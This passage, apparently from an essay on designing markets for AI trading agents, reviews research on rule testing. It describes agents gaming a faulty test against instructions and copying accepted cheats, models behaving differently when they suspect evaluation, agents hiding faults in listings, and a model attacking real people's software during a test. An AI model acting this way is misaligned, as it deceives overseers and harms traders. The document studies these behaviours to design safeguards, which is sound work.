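Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. Its share of the cases in which one side gained and the other lost rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games with a fairness goal, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion games with an efficiency goal. Releasing a new model could now change both the rules the regulator chose and the model it banned, which wasn't always the new one. The effect became rarer once the regulator could ban many models.

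The study ran simulations with older models such as GPT-4o, and it doesn't show that anyone has used this tactic. Real regulators also don't rewrite the rules whenever a fairness score moves by 0.014. A more practical finding is that the regulator's previous choice of rules was no longer the best one after 43% to 53% of releases, so rules that work well with today's agents may need review within months.

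The study measured fairness and efficiency, so it doesn't show how model releases affect honesty in general. However, some of the rules determine what agents must disclose. If a company released a model that would do harm under the existing rules, that alone could in principle push a regulator towards rules that let the company's agents hide more.

A regulator should be suspicious if the release of a new model leads it to change the rules, one side's profits rise, and hardly anyone uses the model. Before making such a change, it should compare each side's payoffs as well as the overall score. It should also test its rules with every model that agents could plausibly switch to, including those that currently have no users.

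### Cheating that spreads among agents

All the rules so far assume that agents respond to what they or their principals gain. This assumption may not hold for the agents with goals of their own that Rauba and colleagues describe. Agents can also copy each other's bad behaviour without any clear goal.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking, which means cheating by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded, spreads in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code tailored to them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

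Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a file that contained their teammates' code and labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. When the file contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In another, the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and that the teammate had received a penalty. This reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

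These results are a serious warning for rules that remove the gain from concealment, but they don't show that such rules fail. Vaid's agents had no money at stake and faced no stated fine of their own. Honest work also looked unsuccessful, because the automatic checks rejected correct code for failing the faulty test. An agent that saw both honest work and cheating rejected had little evidence that honesty would do better. Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%.

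A designer needs to make cheating unprofitable and also make sure agents can see honest behaviour succeed. In a market, this could mean showing agents that a seller who admitted to a defect, such as a sticky shutter, still made a sale. If buyers reject every listing, honest or false, agents learn only that they need to try something else.

Seeing a method of cheating also teaches an agent how to use it. Agents shown a working cheat without being told who wrote it cheated 20% of the time, compared with 7% for agents that weren't shown one. A platform that publishes the full text of a false listing as a warning may therefore teach other sellers to write one. It would be safer to publish the penalty and the type of lie, and show the wording only to investigators.

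Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". In a separate experiment with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

Cheating carried over to new work within the same conversation. On a second problem with no teammates' code to read, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among agents that had started with an empty file and never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new agent for each task might therefore prevent much of the carry-over, but it would also lose useful memory.

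Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. None of the code was labelled. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. On the first problem, cheating had reached 30% of agents after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, cheating did not spread to any other agent.

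Models behaved differently under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a platform can't assume that an agent will resist cheating because of who developed it.

Vaid's findings come from programming, and agents that trade for competing principals may copy each other less than teammates do. The warning signs would still be similar. An operator should worry if false claims cluster among agents that have seen each other's listings, or if an agent keeps making false claims after it stops gaining from them.

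In that case, increasing the penalty may do little. The operator can check claims before accepting them, using tests that agents can't see, and send warnings before a false claim has visibly succeeded. It can also limit what agents can do, as the FCC did with its bid menu. These limits work on agents that miscalculate or copy others as well as on those trying to profit, but only against the kinds of cheating the designer has thought of.

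## Testing a rule change before and after launch

Vaid's agents copied cheats with no money at stake, so agents may still conceal information under a rule that makes concealment unprofitable. A designer has to test the rule on agents, starting in a simulated market. There, the designer sets what the camera is worth to Ana and can check every statement against that value, which only Ana and her agent would know in live trade.

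### Setting up a simulated market

Suppose the designer of a camera marketplace is thinking of requiring a stake behind each claim in the listing form. They could test the idea in four steps.

1. Give each seller's agent a camera, a lowest acceptable price and some private facts. Half the cameras have a sticky shutter.
2. Run the same set of cameras under the old rules and again with stakes, keeping the models, instructions and buyers the same.
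3. Record what each agent knew, what it disclosed, to whom and when.
4. Repeat with new cameras and prices until the comparison is precise enough to act on.

Testing both versions with the same cameras keeps either one from getting more faulty ones by luck. Bansal and colleagues designed their simulated market, which is free to download, so that researchers can add features such as refunds or reviews without rewriting the agents. This makes it easier to change one rule at a time.

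A new rule usually comes with new wording, which can affect agents by itself, as the phrase "price to win" did with Claude Sonnet 5. A third version of the market, with an equally prominent question about the camera's condition but no required stake, can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the wording.

The trial also has to run long enough for agents to adapt. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, the closing rule made a difference only once people had some practice.

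Full records help the designer catch mistakes in the test itself. For the school-matching experiment in *Engineering Simplicity*, the researchers saved the true rankings, the models' complete responses and the decisions the software extracted from those responses, so they could replay any match. Such records would expose an error like the one in Albayaydh and Zhao's early run, where the software read the wrong number as the bid.

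### Measuring concealment and side effects

Each form of concealment needs its own measure.

| Form | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Delay | time between learning a fact and disclosing it |
| Silence | share of relevant facts the agent never discloses |
| Understatement | gap between the assigned limit and the stated one |
| Lying | share of checkable statements that contradict the assigned facts |

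A designer who counts only one of these can badly misjudge a rule. The table shows invented results for a trial in which the stake covers only the listing form and each version includes 500 cameras with a sticky shutter.

| What the seller's agent does about the shutter | Old rules | Stakes on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the form that it works | 300 | 60 |
| Claims this only in a message | 20 | 110 |
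| Never mentions it | 80 | 210 |
| Discloses the fault before payment | 100 | 120 |

False claims in the form fall by 80%, but the share of buyers who learn about the fault rises only from 20% to 24%. Sellers have mostly switched to concealing the fault in messages or by not mentioning it.

These figures cover every listing, including cameras that didn't sell. If the designer counted only sales, a stake that drove away the sellers of faulty cameras would seem to make agents more honest, even if no agent had changed its behaviour.

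The same records can show the rule's side effects: how many worthwhile trades fail, how prices change, and how long a deal takes. Reporting these separately helps because a lower price moves money from seller to buyer, while a lost trade leaves both worse off.

The designer should also measure whether concealment still pays. One way is to replace a seller's agent with simple scripts in turn, one that discloses the fault and several that hide it in different ways, and compare the profits. If hiding still earns more, agents that are honest in the trial may learn to hide faults later. If hiding earns less but the agents still do it, the cause is probably a mistake, a habit or an instruction, and a larger stake may not help.

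### Using models as stand-ins for people

Shah and colleagues propose a cheap way to choose between possible rules for human bidders. The designer tests each rule on several models, with each model bidding only against copies of itself, and ranks the rules by how far the bids are from what theory predicts. The designer then tests the most promising rules in an experiment with paid participants to measure the size of the effects. More than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o cost under $400, compared with about $15,000 for a similar human study.

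The panel is only for ranking rules, because the models' other results didn't match people's. Five private-value auction formats make ten pairs. GPT-4o's results matched people's on which format was harder in eight pairs and differed in two. This gives a Kendall's tau of (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored 0.67 on four formats.

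The sizes and directions of the models' errors were a much less reliable guide to people's errors. People's errors were 4.4 times as large in first-price auctions as in second-price ones, while the ratio for these three models ranged from about 2.5 to 9. About 92% of people's untruthful bids in second-price auctions were too high, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. A designer who relied on GPT-4o's bids would warn people against bidding too low, when their more common mistake is bidding too high.

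Even the rankings need checking, because models can respond in opposite ways, as they did to the clock description of a sealed bid. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend first checking each model against rankings established by human experiments, then looking for agreement across the panel. They also had to reconstruct people's errors from published summaries, so the evidence for the method is still fairly limited.

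This method is meant for markets where people bid, and a market of agents needs a different test. GPT-5-mini was a poor stand-in for people because it bid almost perfectly and made too few errors for the formats to be ranked. But if GPT-5-mini itself will be bidding, the designer needs to know that it bids almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues treat markets of agents as a separate subject. *Engineering Simplicity*, by three of the same researchers, covers that subject and tests models as bidders in their own right.

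A designer of such a market should test the models that will trade in it, with the instructions, tools and memory their principals will give them. The test should include a mix of models, because identical agents can keep prices higher than mixed ones do. The designer can then measure the size of an effect as well as its direction, because the models tested are the traders themselves, not substitutes for them.

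### What 30 auctions can show

In Shah and colleagues' closing-rule test, the decisive bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions under the hard close and 2 of 30 under the soft close. These shares are 63.3% and 6.7%, a difference of about 57 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n* is the number of auctions under each rule, the usual 95% interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

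For these results, the margin of error is 19.4 points, so the interval runs from about 37 to 76 points. The formula is rough when a count is as low as two, but a more careful method gives a similar range of about 34 to 72. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference.

The interval covers only the variation between auctions with the same model, prompt and range of values. Running 3,000 more GPT-4o auctions would narrow the interval but wouldn't show what another model would do. The result might also change if the principal told the agent to win at any price, or if real money were at stake.

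Detecting a smaller effect takes many more auctions. Suppose a rule cuts the share of auctions with a lie from 20% to 10%. With 30 auctions under each rule, the interval for the change would run from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 28. With 300, it would run from a fall of about 4 points to a fall of 16.

### Agents that suspect a test

Agents may behave differently in a simulated market if they suspect it isn't real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people oversee agents are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

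A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting the answer affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more direct measure of that effect from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

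Other evidence suggests that agents can behave either better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that making models less aware of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and making them more aware reduced it. Tests would then make agents look more honest than they are in real use. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in real use. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed the results substantially, and a wrong description had the opposite effect to a correct one.

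A designer therefore can't apply a standard correction to simulation results. Suppose agents lie in 40% of real trades under the old rules and would lie in 20% with stakes. If suspicion halves lying under both sets of rules, the simulation shows 20% and 10%, which ranks the rules correctly but shows only half the true effect. If suspicion stops the lying, both figures are zero and the stakes appear to have no effect.

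It would be worse if the new rule itself made agents suspicious. A notice about stakes for false claims could make an agent think someone is testing its honesty. Agents might then lie less in that version of the simulation and go back to lying in 40% of trades after launch. The version with a prominent question but no stake would help detect this.

More realistic simulations should make agents less likely to suspect a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a model write the next reply. A separate GPT-5.2 judge classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those from each ordinary set of tests. The judge seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.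 A simulated market with 500 tidy listings, each with exactly one fault, might look just as artificial.

A marketplace could replay its recorded negotiations in the same way, adding the new rule's text and seeing what the agent writes next. But the earlier messages would still have been written under the old rules. If stakes would lead buyers to ask about the shutter sooner, the recordings wouldn't contain those questions.

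The designer can also measure the effect of suspicion by adding a line to half the runs that tells agents they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that one such line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cut cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. If a rule reduces lying by about the same amount with and without the line, suspicion is less likely to explain the reduction. This check is weak if the agents already assume they are in a test.

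Lies told in a simulation still matter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which a model tried to attack real people's software during a test. In replays, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Honest behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, because it may not continue once the agent believes a trade is real.

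The scripted sellers hide the fault whether or not the market is real, so they can show whether lying is profitable even when the other agents are behaving unusually well. However, buyers that suspect a test may still check claims more carefully than usual.

### Introducing the rule in stages

In live trade, agents have less reason to suspect a test, but the platform no longer knows their private information. It can learn some of it later by inspecting a random sample of the cameras sold. An outside researcher could also ask principals for their price limits before trading starts and compare the answers with what their agents tell others.

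The platform should measure lying through random inspections, carried out at the same rate under both rules, rather than through proven complaints. If stakes encourage buyers to check more claims, proven complaints may rise even while lying falls.

Testing the new rule on whole markets is also better than testing it on some sellers within a market, because sellers affect each other. In the simulated shop with staked claims, a staked product outsold an unstaked one in the same market by 0.30 units per round, but outsold a product in a market without stakes by only 0.12. The other 0.18 came from lower sales of unstaked products in the market with stakes.

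Suppose the camera marketplace operates in eight cities. It picks four at random to switch to the new rule in March, and the rest switch in September. By August, inspectors find that false claims have fallen from 20% to 12% in the first four cities and from 20% to 17% in the others. The estimated effect of the rule is 5 points, not 8, because something else reduced false claims by 3 points everywhere. If the later cities show a similar drop after September, the first result is less likely to be a coincidence.

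A test in eight cities covers only eight markets, even if it includes thousands of sales. There are 70 ways to choose which four cities get the new rule early. If false claims fall more in all four early cities than in any of the others, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. With only four cities, two of them early, the same pattern would happen by chance one time in six, so the platform couldn't learn much.

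Cities that share many of the same agents make a poor comparison, since an agent may carry habits from one to the other. The platform also has to keep the comparison going long enough for slow effects to appear. Goke and colleagues could follow the slow fall in prices on the Xandr ad exchange only because some publishers hadn't switched yet.

### Trials with real goods

The Xandr switches are a good example of a live rule change, but they involved specialised bidding programs rather than language-model agents. *Project Deal* offers a useful design for testing those agents, although Anthropic varied the models, not the rules.

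Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people in each. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees didn't learn which copy's deals were real until they had completed a survey about the results.

A platform could run two copies of its market under the old rules and two under the new ones. Running two of each would give some idea of how much results vary by chance. Anthropic's interviews also recorded what people hoped to charge or were willing to pay, so a similar trial could compare those figures with what the agents said. But only one copy can involve real exchanges, because people can sell each item only once.

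*Project Deal* also shows why a platform shouldn't judge a rule by how satisfied people are. Opus got better prices than Haiku, but people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. If people don't notice that their agent got a worse price, they may also not notice that another agent misled it.

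### Testing again when models change

A new model can make the existing rules a poor choice, as in Shapira and colleagues' simulations, so the platform should repeat its tests whenever a widely used model changes or agents get new tools or memory. It should draw new values and faults each time, in case agents have seen the old ones.

Replayed conversations are well suited to forecasting a new model's behavior, because the rules stay the same and only the model changes. Williams and colleagues used them to predict how often new models would misbehave after release, then compared the predictions with the real rates. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

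The forecasts of exact rates were less dependable. One form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted, mostly because the replays didn't fully reproduce real conditions. A marketplace could make similar forecasts of false claims before it admits a new model, but it should expect the forecasts to be more reliable about whether the rate will rise or fall than about the exact rate.

The platform often won't know that an agent has changed models. It can prepare by keeping a few randomly chosen markets on the old rule after the full launch, though traders there will face the old rule's problems for longer. If false claims later rise under both rules, the agents themselves have probably changed. A rise only under the new rule may mean that agents have found a way around it.
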